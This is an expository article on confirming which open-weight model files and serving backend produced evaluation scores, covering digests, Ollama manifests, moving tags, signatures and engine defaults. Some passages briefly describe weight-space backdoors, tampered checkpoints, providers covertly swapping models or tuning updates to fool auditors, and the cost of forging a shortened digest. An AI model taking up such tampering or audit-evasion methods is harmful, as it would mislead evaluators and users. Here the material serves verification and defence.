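# Verifying model and backend identity in evaluations of open-weight models

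## What is being evaluated when a study names an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so that other people can download and run it. Well-known families include Llama, Qwen and Gemma. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Evaluators test open-weight models for traits such as arithmetic skill, factual knowledge and willingness to help with harmful requests. They send a set of prompts, score the responses and publish the result under the model's name.

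When a study names an open-weight model, the name stands for particular files, run on particular hardware by software with its own version and settings. These should be easier to identify than what is behind a commercial chatbot, which its owner can alter at any time, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend open weights partly for that reason. But they also warn that open weights make a stable version possible without guaranteeing one. A developer can replace or withdraw the files, so researchers should record where and when they downloaded them and, if the license allows, keep a copy.

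Even a careful reader can be unable to tell which model files a paper used. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) calls this problem "model ambiguity". One name covers several versions, and a small change to a tokenizer or system prompt can alter behavior without changing the name. For open-weight models, the paper recommends stating the exact version, for instance by commit ID, and the numerical precision of the weights.

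### From the script to the scored answer

When a study puts an arithmetic question from a benchmark to a model it calls "Llama 3.1 8B", its script wraps the question in a message, adds settings such as a maximum answer length, and sends everything to an address along with a model name. That address may belong to the evaluator's own machine, to a host (a company that runs open-weight models and sells access to them), or to a router (a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts). A router can send consecutive questions from the same benchmark to different companies. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used the router OpenRouter to reach 33 hosts through a single interface.

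Every question sent to a model, by whatever route, reaches an inference engine such as vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama, which loads the weights and generates text. The model's name must then be matched to specific files. Ollama, for example, accepts a tag such as "llama3.1:8b" and looks up the files the tag currently points to. Those files may hold a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and so changes their values. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, fetched their local models by tag, and Ollama's default for those tags was a roughly four-bit format. Developers commonly release weights at sixteen bits, so someone who accepts the default is testing different weights from the ones the developer released.

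The question must still be converted into a form the model can process. A chat message records who is speaking and what they wrote, but the model takes a single sequence. The chat template specifies how to write the conversation as one string, with markers where each turn begins and ends. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are numbered word fragments, and the model receives only the numbers. If the script also offers the model tools, such as a function for running code, the serving software writes the tool descriptions into the prompt and afterwards tries to parse a tool call from the generated text. Tang and Zheng stress that both steps happen outside the weights.

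The serving backend can change a prompt even after the evaluator's script has applied the chat template. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) applied the template in its script and turned on Ollama's raw-text option, but Ollama still added an extra beginning-of-sequence token to the start of the prompt.

The engine then uses the weights to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures it picks partly at random. If the script omits a setting, the engine uses its own default. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama by default penalized tokens that had already appeared, which matters for a model that reasons by repeating intermediate numbers. Engines also do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently,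 so they may pick different tokens when two scores are nearly tied, and every later token depends on that pick.

Finally, the engine turns the tokens back into text. The script then searches the text for a number, compares it with the answer key and records whether the answer is right.

All the serving machinery on this route (engine, version, settings, hardware) makes up the backend. For hosted models Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, go further and treat the thing that a customer uses as a "service object", which they write as

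S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t).

Here v is the model variant, p the provider, π the interface it supports, W the amount of text it accepts, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. These terms are meant to describe what customers experience, so not all of them matter to an evaluator. Price does not affect a score, but a context limit does if it cuts off a long prompt, and so does a time-out if the script counts it as a wrong answer.

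Li and colleagues also separate claims by how precisely they identify a model. A checkpoint-level claim concerns the exact released weights and needs evidence about those weights. A variant-level claim concerns a named version, such as the instruction-tuned or the dated release, and a family-level claim covers a group of related versions. If the only evidence is the name in a host's catalog, "We tested Llama 3.1 8B" is a variant-level claim, even though it sounds like a checkpoint-level one.

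What a study should hold constant depends on its question. Tang and Zheng distinguish comparing models under a standard protocol, where every model should use the same serving interface, from assessing a model and server as one deployable system, where each model may reasonably have the template and parser that suit it. Both are legitimate, but it is a mistake to measure the system and report the result as a property of the weights.

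### Match, mismatch and unknown

The approved identity is the combination of weights, accompanying files and backend that the evaluators fix before the study runs. The served identity is the combination that produced a given response. It is defined for each response because the combination can change during a run.

Evaluators usually compare the two using a digest, a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes and that changes when the bytes change. Comparing the weights has three possible outcomes.

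| Outcome | What the evaluator holds | What follows about the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | A digest of the served files, equal to the approved one | The approved weights produced the response |
| Mismatch | A digest of the served files, different from the approved one | Other files produced the response |
| Unknown | No digest of the served files | Nothing, in either direction |

The check needs an unknown category for studies that don't record a digest. If an evaluator counts a missing digest as a pass, the check can never catch anybody who neglects to record one, and the worst-documented study passes most easily. Counting it as a failure asserts a mismatch that nobody observed, and a mismatch needs evidence just as a match does. It would also declare many sound results false because of poor bookkeeping.

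The same split appears in other fields. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) applies it to software that must find the right surface in an engineering drawing. The software reports a match only if exactly one candidate meets every requirement, a mismatch if it has confirmed that no candidate exists, and "unresolved" if several candidates fit or it cannot read a required attribute. Similarly, when Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers for methodological pitfalls, their reviewers could mark a pitfall "unclear from text" instead of "present" or "not present".

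An evaluator can record these outcomes separately and still treat them the same way in the analysis. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) excludes both runs with changed provenance and runs with missing provenance. That is a sensible rule for a study that planned to make a claim about specific weights, since neither kind of run can support the claim. The evaluator should still report which of the two occurred. After a mismatch, the result can be reported under the weights that were actually used, provided the digest can be traced to known files. If the digest is unknown, the result can't be attributed to any specific weights.

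The same three outcomes apply to each remaining part of the identity. For example, a study can have matching weights, a mismatched engine version and no record of the chat template.

### Claims that stay attached to a system

Match and mismatch concern the evaluators' own run. Someone who reads the paper a year later has the further problem of finding the evaluated system again. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) provides definitions for this problem.

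A resolution is a mapping from identifiers to system configurations, r: I → S ∪ {⊥}, that returns ⊥ if an identifier leads to no configuration. A resolution is stable for an identifier in a stated context if it returns the same configuration every time. The context may be a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination of these. For example, the resolution of "llama3.1:8b" may be stable on one machine over an afternoon but unstable across many machines over a year. The comparison with Git, the version-control system, carries over well to model files. A Git branch moves to newer work by design, a tag stays put only by convention, and a commit hash is stable because Git computes it from the content.

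A claim about a system is bound if its identifier resolves to something and the result stays the same throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise the claim is unbound. The name of a deleted repository meets only the second condition because it always resolves to nothing, so a claim that depends on it no longer refers to anything.

Ristea and Mavroudis split every safety claim into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that some configuration was tested and showed the claimed property. The referential assertion is that people who use the identifier in the stated context reach that configuration. The first can be true while the second is false. Suppose a team finds in March that a hosted model refuses all requests for malware, and in April the host replaces the files but keeps the name. The March finding may be correct about the March system, but nobody can now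 reach that system. If a second team gets malware out of the model in June, it cannot tell whether the first team made an error, used a different method or tested a different model.

Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when one identifier leads to "materially different" configurations. The person making the claim has to judge which differences are material, and the answer depends on the claim. A driver update that occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen may not matter for a refusal rate, but it would invalidate a study of exact token probabilities. If every difference counted as material, hardly any hosted service would be stable. Their measurements of OpenAI's services showed that the backend a provider reports can change even under a dated model name.

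Either binding or matching can hold without the other. If a study runs the wrong weights but keeps complete records, the run is a mismatch, but a claim about the weights it actually ran is still bound, because anybody can fetch them and repeat the test. A claim can also be unbound even though the weights match the approved digest, if the score depended on an engine version that nobody recorded.

A reader usually needs several links to identify a hosted model. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes a "chain of custody" that connects the identifier in a provider's response, the version that underwent the published safety evaluation, and the content policy that governed that version. The study examined nine companies that serve their own models and found no complete chain, even where the company published extensive evaluations. When a third party hosts open weights, the chain needs another link,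 from the developer's files to the host's machines.

### Three kinds of harm

A study can credit a result to the wrong model. In April 2025, LMArena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes, listed a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the downloadable model. LMArena then explained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta had customized the listed version to please human voters. To correct this, LMArena added the released weights as a separate entry, which it could do because it knew what each entry contained.

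The backend can also distort a comparison even when every model is the right one. Tang and Zheng sent the same tool-use request to several models through Ollama, which refused it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model ran. Their test harness saved these refusals in a way that made it look as though the models had chosen not to use a tool. llama.cpp accepted the request with the same weight files. Checking digests would not have exposed the problem, because the weights were correct.

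Some results cannot be reproduced, whether or not they were correct. Ghifiardi and Rachman audited a score they had published for their own security tool and could not regenerate it, because they had not kept the individual outputs and the recorded code version was created after the run began. A missing model digest has the same effect, because nobody can recover the exact system that produced the published score.

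### Accident and deliberate substitution

Many changes in model identity involve no bad faith. While Ghifiardi and Rachman were comparing models on a single laptop-class machine, an automatic Ollama compatibility update redirected two of the models to new weight files mid-run. Hosts also make routine changes, and Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety fixes, capacity management and staged rollouts among the ordinary reasons one name covers several configurations.

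A provider may deliberately substitute another model to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the model a customer pays for with an alternative that the provider actually runs, which may be a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, both cheaper to serve. The paper notes that a provider may also reroute requests under heavy load without intending to deceive. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a more calculated case, the concealed update, in which a provider changes the system and tunes the new version to give the old answers on the tests an auditor is likely to use.

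The Llama 4 episode doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Mark Zuckerberg said afterwards, in an interview excerpt posted by Willison (2025), that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version for the top of the ranking and that the released model had no such tuning. But the entry was labelled "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, though it objects that readers had no indication that the results were not those of the free model. The evidence supports the conclusion that the customization was deliberate and the disclosure inadequate, but it doesn't by itself establish a plan to mislead.

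*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access mostly to closed models. It treats differences in behavior, model substitution and the operator's intent as separate questions. Outputs that differ from the official service's show a difference in behavior, which an unstable server could also cause. Outputs that resemble a specific other model's are probabilistic evidence of substitution. Neither finding reveals the operator's intent, which is hard to infer from outside.

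An accidental model swap invalidates the label on a published score as much as a fraudulent one, but the motive affects which checks are useful. Evaluators who run the model on their own machine will notice an automatic update if they read the digest before and after each request. Metadata from a remote host is not reliable evidence against fraud, because a host that is hiding a cheaper copy also controls the metadata it returns.

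## What does a model digest identify, and what does it leave out?

A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any size and returns a value of fixed length. Ollama uses SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long and usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. HexDocs' *Ollama.Blob*, the manual of a client library for Ollama, lists the digest of "hello" as 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824. The test code in docs.rs' *oci-unpack 0.1.1* has a 64-digit value for "abc" that begins ba7816bf. The digest of a billion-byte weight file also has 64 digits.

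The same bytes always give the same SHA-256 digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. If two files have the same digest, they can therefore be treated as identical for practical purposes. If the digests differ, they don't show how much the files differ, which could be by one rounding error or because they contain unrelated models.

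This sensitivity is useful because behavioral tests can miss small edits. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002 percent of the entries in the model Phi-2 so that a trigger made it produce a chosen marker. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked. Comparing the digests of the two weight files would show that the file had changed.

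Ollama also names each stored file, or blob, by its SHA-256 digest, according to the documentation of its storage code, pkg.go.dev's *blob* (2025). This arrangement is called content addressing. Blobs are immutable because changed content would belong under a different name.

### One Ollama model, from tag to weights

When an evaluator asks Ollama for "llama3.2:1b", a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, Ollama fills in the missing parts of the name. The defaults in its source code are the registry "registry.ollama.ai", the namespace "library" and, if the user gives no tag, the tag "latest". A model with the same name in another namespace is a separate package, so a study should record the full name.

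The full name leads to the manifest, a small text file that lists the parts of the package, which Ollama calls layers. Ollama's *manifest* (2025), which documents the format, gives each layer a digest, a size and a media type that tells the software what the layer is for. The source code of a third-party tool, docs.rs' *anamnesis 0.6.5*, includes the manifest of llama3.2:1b, with these contents:

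| Part | First twelve digits of the digest | Size in bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | 4f659a1e86d7 | 485 |
| Weights | 74701a8c35f6 | 1,321,082,688 |
| Template | 966de95ca8a6 | 1,429 |
| License | fcc5a6bec9da | 7,711 |

The software finds the weights by reading the weight layer's digest and opening the blob named after it. The blob is a GGUF file, which holds the model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) and descriptive metadata. This package has no layer for default parameters, but others do. For example, the parameters in Ollama's package for DeepSeek-R1 include a list of strings at which generation should stop.

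The manifest also has a digest, which Ollama's storage code returns when it looks up a name. If someone changes one word of the template in llama3.2:1b, the template layer gets a new digest. The manifest lists that digest, so the manifest's own digest changes too. The weight layer keeps its digest, which begins 74701a8c35f6, so an evaluator who recorded only that digest would miss the edit. Someone who recorded only the manifest digest could tell that something had changed but would need the old manifest to find out what. The manifest is under a kilobyte, so it makes sense to save the whole file.

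Evaluators often get their digest from Ollama's API. Ollama's *List models* describes the value as a "SHA256 digest identifier of the model contents", which doesn't specify which bytes Ollama hashed. Evaluators can check whether it was the manifest file by hashing that file and comparing the two values. The same listing has fields for a remote model and a remote host, because an entry can stand for a model that runs on another machine. If those fields are filled in, the local digest isn't good evidence about the weights on that machine.

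### Repository commits

Hugging Face, where many developers publish open weights, keeps each model in a Git repository. A revision's commit hash covers every file in that revision, including the weights, tokenizer files, template and README. It also covers the author, date, commit message and previous commit. If somebody uploads identical files to a second repository, the weight files keep their SHA-256 values but the commit hash is different.

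A commit hash usually has 40 digits because Git normally uses SHA-1, an older hash function with a shorter output than SHA-256. Researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. This hardly matters for ordinary record-keeping, but evaluators concerned about deliberate tampering should also record the SHA-256 hash of each weight file.

The next table shows which identifiers change when someone edits part of a package and publishes the result under the old tag.

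| Edit | SHA-256 of the weight file | Ollama manifest digest | Hugging Face commit hash | Tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One weight | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Chat template in its own file | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Packaged default parameters | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| License text | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Spacing in the manifest | Same | Changes | Does not apply | Same |
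| Engine version, or a setting sent with a request | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The manifest digest and the commit hash cover more than the weight digest, but they also change more often for reasons that don't affect the model's responses, such as a correction to the license.

An Ollama request can include its own template, system message and generation options, which override the packaged ones. Even a matching manifest digest therefore doesn't guarantee that the packaged template was used, so an evaluator has to save the requests as well.

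### Tags that move

A tag is only a pointer, so it stays the same through every edit in the table. Willison noticed one pointing to a different model after DeepSeek released an update to its R1 model. Ollama's tag "deepseek-r1:8B" had pointed to a model built on Llama a week earlier, but now pointed to one built on Qwen3, another company's base model. Willison linked to a copy in the Internet Archive to show where the tag had pointed before.

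Moving a tag doesn't by itself replace files that someone has already downloaded. Ollama's page for the model tells people with an older version to run the download command again. Two laboratories could therefore test "deepseek-r1:8B" on the same day and use models from different families, depending on when each last downloaded it. The change can also happen without any action by the user, as Ghifiardi and Rachman found when an automatic update redirected their models mid-run.

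Willison recommended a longer tag, "deepseek-r1:8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0", which includes the release, the base model and the quantization, so a reader can tell that the model isn't the Llama version. But the tag's owner could still point it at other files, so a study should also give a digest, which lets readers check the model's identity.

### What a shortened digest loses

Papers and web pages often print only the start of a digest. The registry page for another Llama 3.2 package, Ollama's *llama3.2:1b-text-q6_K*, shows the identifier 8ed38933c055. These twelve hexadecimal digits carry 48 bits, or about 281 trillion possible values, so accidental matches are unlikely. In a registry with a million manifests, the chance that any two would share their first twelve digits is about 0.2 percent.

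A twelve-digit prefix is much weaker protection against a deliberate match. An attacker would need about 2^48 attempts on average to produce an altered manifest whose digest begins with a given twelve digits. That takes about eight hours at ten billion hashes per second, which a single high-end graphics card can reach. The attacker can create plenty of variants to try by adding spaces, which don't change a manifest's meaning. An attacker who prepares both the harmless and the harmful version needs only about 2^24 attempts, or seventeen million. A brute-force search for a match to a given full digest would take about 2^256 attempts.

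A prefix is also hard to use later. Ollama's source code rejects any digest without all 64 digits when it looks for a blob. A reader can compute the full digest and compare the beginning while the package is still available, but nobody can recover the missing 52 digits after it disappears. A reader also can't tell from a bare prefix in a paper whether it came from the manifest or the weight file. These two digests are never equal, so comparing one with the other gives a mismatch even when the model is correct.

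### Identical weights with different digests

Different digests prove that two files differ, but the model's weights may still be the same. Correcting the model's name in a GGUF file's metadata changes the file's digest. Splitting the same weights into four files instead of eight also produces files with different digests.

Ollama's format allows two ways of packaging a model. In llama3.2:1b, one layer holds all the weights. In its format documentation of September 2025, Ollama calls that layer type deprecated and tells people to give each tensor a separate layer, labelled with its name, numerical type and shape. The same weights would have a single digest under the old arrangement and a list of digests, one for each tensor, under the new one. The manifest in docs.rs, which matches a later Ollama version, 0.24.0, still has the single weight layer.

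Evaluators can compare weights independently of their packaging by hashing each tensor separately. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare a clean GGUF file of the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model with a deliberately altered copy, hashing the stored bytes of every tensor along with all the metadata fields. Six tensors differed, the metadata was identical, and neither file had a tensor that the other lacked. The method could also show that two packages of the same model have identical weights even though their file digests differ.

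The method only works if both files store the numbers in the same format. Quantization rewrites the bytes of most tensors, so their hashes will differ no matter how faithful the copy is. Hashing can show that a quantized copy differs from the original, but it can't measure how differently the copy behaves.

An evaluator who logs a mismatch should therefore record which comparison failed, as in "The manifest digest differs, all tensors agree, the template differs." Someone reading only "digest mismatch" might reasonably conclude that the study used the wrong weights.

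### Identical weights with different behavior

Deployments with matching weight digests can also behave very differently. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a contributor's attempt to run Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM version 0.11.0. The contributor used commit 09d5f937 of the repository Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and tested the setup with Moonshot's public benchmark for how well hosts handle tool calls. Over 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The vLLM setup made 248, of which 218 were valid.

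Most of the shortfall came from a missing piece of the prompt. Kimi's template is supposed to add markers after the user's message to open the assistant's turn, and software requests them with an option called add_generation_prompt. Kimi's tokenizer accepted this option only through a catch-all argument. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a tokenizer declares, so it dropped this one without reporting an error. The prompt ended at the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. The contributor located the fault by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level endpoint, which eliminated most of the failures.

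Another fault occurred in conversations with earlier tool calls. The text field of a tool-call message can be an empty string, which vLLM converted into a list containing one empty text item. Kimi's template expected a string, so it wrote the list into the prompt as literal code.

vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls after the model had generated them. Its parser expected an identifier such as "functions.search:2" and failed when the model wrote "search:2". The model tended to do this when the conversation history contained identifiers in another system's style. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before they reach the model, a step that the contributor's setup lacked.

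Moonshot's engineers then corrected the tokenizer configuration and the template in the repository, and the contributor repeated the benchmark. The article's results table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 with format errors, while its text gives 971 and 316. By either count, valid calls rose more than fourfold. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting the tokens the model can generate.

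The repairs that vLLM describes didn't change the weights, so the weight files would have had the same digests before and after. The commit hash did differ, and the article advises users to take a version whose template is newer than a particular commit. But some relevant changes wouldn't have altered the commit hash either. The contributor also proposed a patch to vLLM that would let the missing option through, and with it the old commit would have produced a different prompt without any change to the digests of the model files.

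The article gives vLLM's version only for the first run, so readers can't attribute the whole improvement to the repository. The case is still strong evidence that a weight digest is not enough, because the contributor traced each fault to a specific step outside the weights. For subtle prompt errors, the article recommends inspecting the final token IDs sent to the model. An evaluator who saves these IDs can compare two runs directly, whichever software layer caused the difference.

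### What a signature adds

A digest only helps if the evaluator has a trustworthy value to compare it with. Someone who breaks into a download site can replace a weight file and post the new file's SHA-256 next to it, and the two will match. Tanveer points out that checksums in general verify equality with an expected digest, and that their value as evidence of origin depends on how that digest was authenticated.

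In Ollama's storage code, the Put function takes data with an expected digest and rejects data that doesn't match, while the Import function computes a digest from whatever data it receives. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, Import is unsafe for untrusted data, such as data from a network, and the caller is responsible for the data's integrity.

A digital signature connects a digest to the holder of a key. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid for that exact digest. An attacker without the private key can replace the file and its digest but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement. Since a manifest contains the digest of each file, one signature on the manifest protects the whole package.

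Fogel and colleagues built a verifier that compares a model's files with a manifest signed by the producer. The manifest ties an approved model revision to the digest of every weight file. Before the model loads, the verifier checks the signature, recomputes all the digests and rejects the package if any file is missing, extra or modified. They tested it on the full 176-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next checkpoint. It accepted the original, rejected a copy in which they had changed 0.019 percent of the parameters, and correctly identified the six affected tensors.

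The test covered only one model and one kind of alteration, and its result follows almost automatically from how hash functions work. But it does show that the procedure is usable at the size of a large current model. It also shows why partial checks are risky. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains a lookup table of about 51 billion parameters, which the alteration left unchanged, so a verifier that hashed only this table would have accepted the altered model. Similarly, a verifier would miss changes to a chat template that the publisher left out of the signed manifest.

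The evaluator still has to decide whose signature to accept. A developer's signature on the original files doesn't cover a GGUF conversion that a volunteer made from them. The volunteer can sign the conversion, but that signature only identifies the volunteer and isn't evidence that the conversion was accurate. An old release's signature also stays valid after the developer replaces the release, so the verifier must compare the revision with the approved one.

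Signing doesn't make a model safe. Fogel and colleagues state that their verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, or one that passed through a compromised build or signing system. Tanveer similarly separates authenticating a checkpoint's source from establishing how the checkpoint behaves in a particular deployment. With a valid signature, an evaluator can be assured that a safety test will run on the developer's files, but still needs the test to learn how the model behaves.

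The verifier's guarantee also ends when the model loads. Fogel and colleagues say it can't detect modifications made after verification, so a program that alters the weights in memory would leave the signature and the digests on disk intact.

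## How far can the inference engine alone change the results?

Matching every digest gives an evaluator no information about the engine that ran the files. To measure how much the engine matters, Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared the results with reference results from Hugging Face's transformers library. The main runs used a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) and a fixed version of each engine.

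The models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B answer directly. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The four benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school-level math problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

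Pape and colleagues tried to remove every source of variation except the inference engine. They used greedy decoding (temperature zero) and loaded the models in FP16, a sixteen-bit number format. Their script applied the chat template, and each engine handled one prompt at a time so that other prompts couldn't affect the calculation. They ran every combination with twelve random seeds and averaged the scores. The weight files still differed slightly, because llama.cpp and Ollama ran FP16 copies in GGUF format.

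### How much the scores moved

The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each model and benchmark, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
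| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The DeepSeek model had the largest gap, scoring 78.47 percent on GSM8K with transformers and 61.87 percent with Ollama. Ollama also caused most of Llama's ten-point gap on the same benchmark. Without Ollama, the gap shrinks to about 4.9 points for DeepSeek and 0.7 points for Llama. The GGUF format is unlikely to be the cause, since the DeepSeek model scored 78.24 percent with llama.cpp, which also used GGUF.

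The gap of 16.6 points is an extreme case. The median of the twenty gaps is about 3.3 points, and the scores of the three Qwen3 models hardly changed on GSM8K. Even 3.3 points is large in a field where, as Pape and colleagues point out, new methods often claim improvements of a fraction of a point.

Scores also hide some of the change, because an engine can lose some questions and gain others. Pape and colleagues therefore calculated a disagreement rate, the share of questions on which an engine's answer differs from the reference answer, whether or not either is correct:

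D = (1/N) Σ 1(y ≠ y_ref).

Here N is the number of questions, y is the engine's answer, y_ref is the reference answer, and the term in the sum is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, Ollama disagreed with transformers on 361 questions, or 27.37 percent, but answered only 219 fewer correctly. The other 142 disagreements had no net effect on the score, either because both answers were wrong or because Ollama's gains on some questions offset its losses on others. All 361 disagreements would affect an analysis of individual responses.

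On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's responses were also more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average with Ollama than with transformers, so the results of a study of how long models reason would have differed greatly depending on the engine.

To test safety, Pape and colleagues used JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to produce harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently, but the success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines. That difference is enough to change whether a model passes if a study sets its pass mark near the measured rate. The cause is unclear because the experiments on individual causes covered only GSM8K and GPQA. GPT-4o mini graded the responses, so inconsistent grading may account for part of the difference.

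### Why repeated runs don't reveal the difference

Ollama's score of 61.87 and the transformers score of 78.47 both had a standard deviation of 0.00 across the twelve seeds. A seed controls the random choice among tokens, and greedy decoding makes no random choice, so the twelve runs mostly repeated the same calculation. If an engine alters every prompt in the same way, it will produce the same distorted score every time. An evaluator with only the Ollama results would see no variation and might conclude that the score was accurate to two decimal places.

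Some combinations did vary. With vLLM, Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.56 points on GPQA despite greedy decoding. SimpleQA scores varied slightly under every engine, probably because GPT-4o mini graded those answers as well. These variations are worth reporting, but they only measure how consistent a single setup is across repeated runs.

Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't solve the problem either. When Pape and colleagues repeated GSM8K at temperature 0.7, the DeepSeek model averaged 61.7 percent with Ollama, with a standard deviation of one point across seeds. The error bar now looked realistic, but it was far too narrow to include the other engines' results. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting variation within an engine separately from differences between engines, and publishing the score for each question so that others can make paired comparisons.

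### Defaults that change the prompt or the choice of token

Most of the largest gaps came from engine defaults that an evaluator can correct. Ollama added an extra beginning-of-sequence token to the start of prompts for Llama and the DeepSeek model, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use such a token.

Ollama's default repetition penalty was 1.1. In the usual method, the engine divides a repeated token's score by the penalty if the score is positive, so a score of 22 drops to 20, below a new token's score of 21. This discourages endless copying, but it also discourages repeating numbers, which math solutions need to do.

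Pape and colleagues corrected one feature at a time and measured the change from the original score. The results for the two affected engines, in percentage points, were:

| Engine and model | Single change | GSM8K | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Remove the added token | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Turn off the repetition penalty | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Turn off prefix caching | −1.06 | +1.01 |
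| Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | Remove the added token | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | Turn off the repetition penalty | +11.67 | +1.52 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | Turn off prefix caching | −0.47 | +3.54 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | Remove the added token | +4.70 | 0.00 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | Change how it breaks ties | +0.06 | −3.54 |

For LMDeploy on GSM8K, removing the added token raised the DeepSeek model's score from 73.54 to 78.24, closing nearly all of the gap to the reference score of 78.47.

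For the DeepSeek model, the gains from correcting two Ollama defaults add up to 19.02 points, which would raise the score to 80.89, well above the reference. But the gains can't simply be added, because each was measured from the same faulty starting point. A question that either correction can fix alone counts in both gains, while one that needs both corrections counts in neither. Only a run with both corrections would show their combined effect, and the published tables don't include one. The two defaults probably account for much of the 16.6-point gap, but these results don't justify assigning each a fixed share.

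A correction also doesn't necessarily bring a score closer to the reference. With Ollama's added token removed, Llama scored 26.77 on GPQA, about two points above its score with transformers. Turning off the penalty changed some of Qwen3 4B's answers but not its score on either benchmark.

These faults resemble the tool-use failures that Tang and Zheng found in Ollama, where software outside the weights determined the result. An evaluator can specify the repetition penalty in every request. The added token is harder to notice because the script's log of the prompt won't contain it.

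### Rounding and the order of addition

Other differences remain after the prompts and settings match. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a sixteen-bit format that keeps fewer digits than FP16.

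The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly more than halfway to the next value and rounds up to 1.0078125. If the computer starts with 1 and adds 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. The two orders give different answers, though both follow the rules of the format.

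A language model performs many such additions for every token, and engines arrange them differently to save time. With prefix caching, for example, when several prompts start with the same text, the engine keeps its intermediate results for that text and computes only the rest. This divides the prompt into pieces and changes the order of addition. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, turning prefix caching off changed scores by between −1.06 and +3.54 points, with no consistent direction. llama.cpp and Ollama also add up intermediate results in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, so they round differently from a calculation entirely in FP16.

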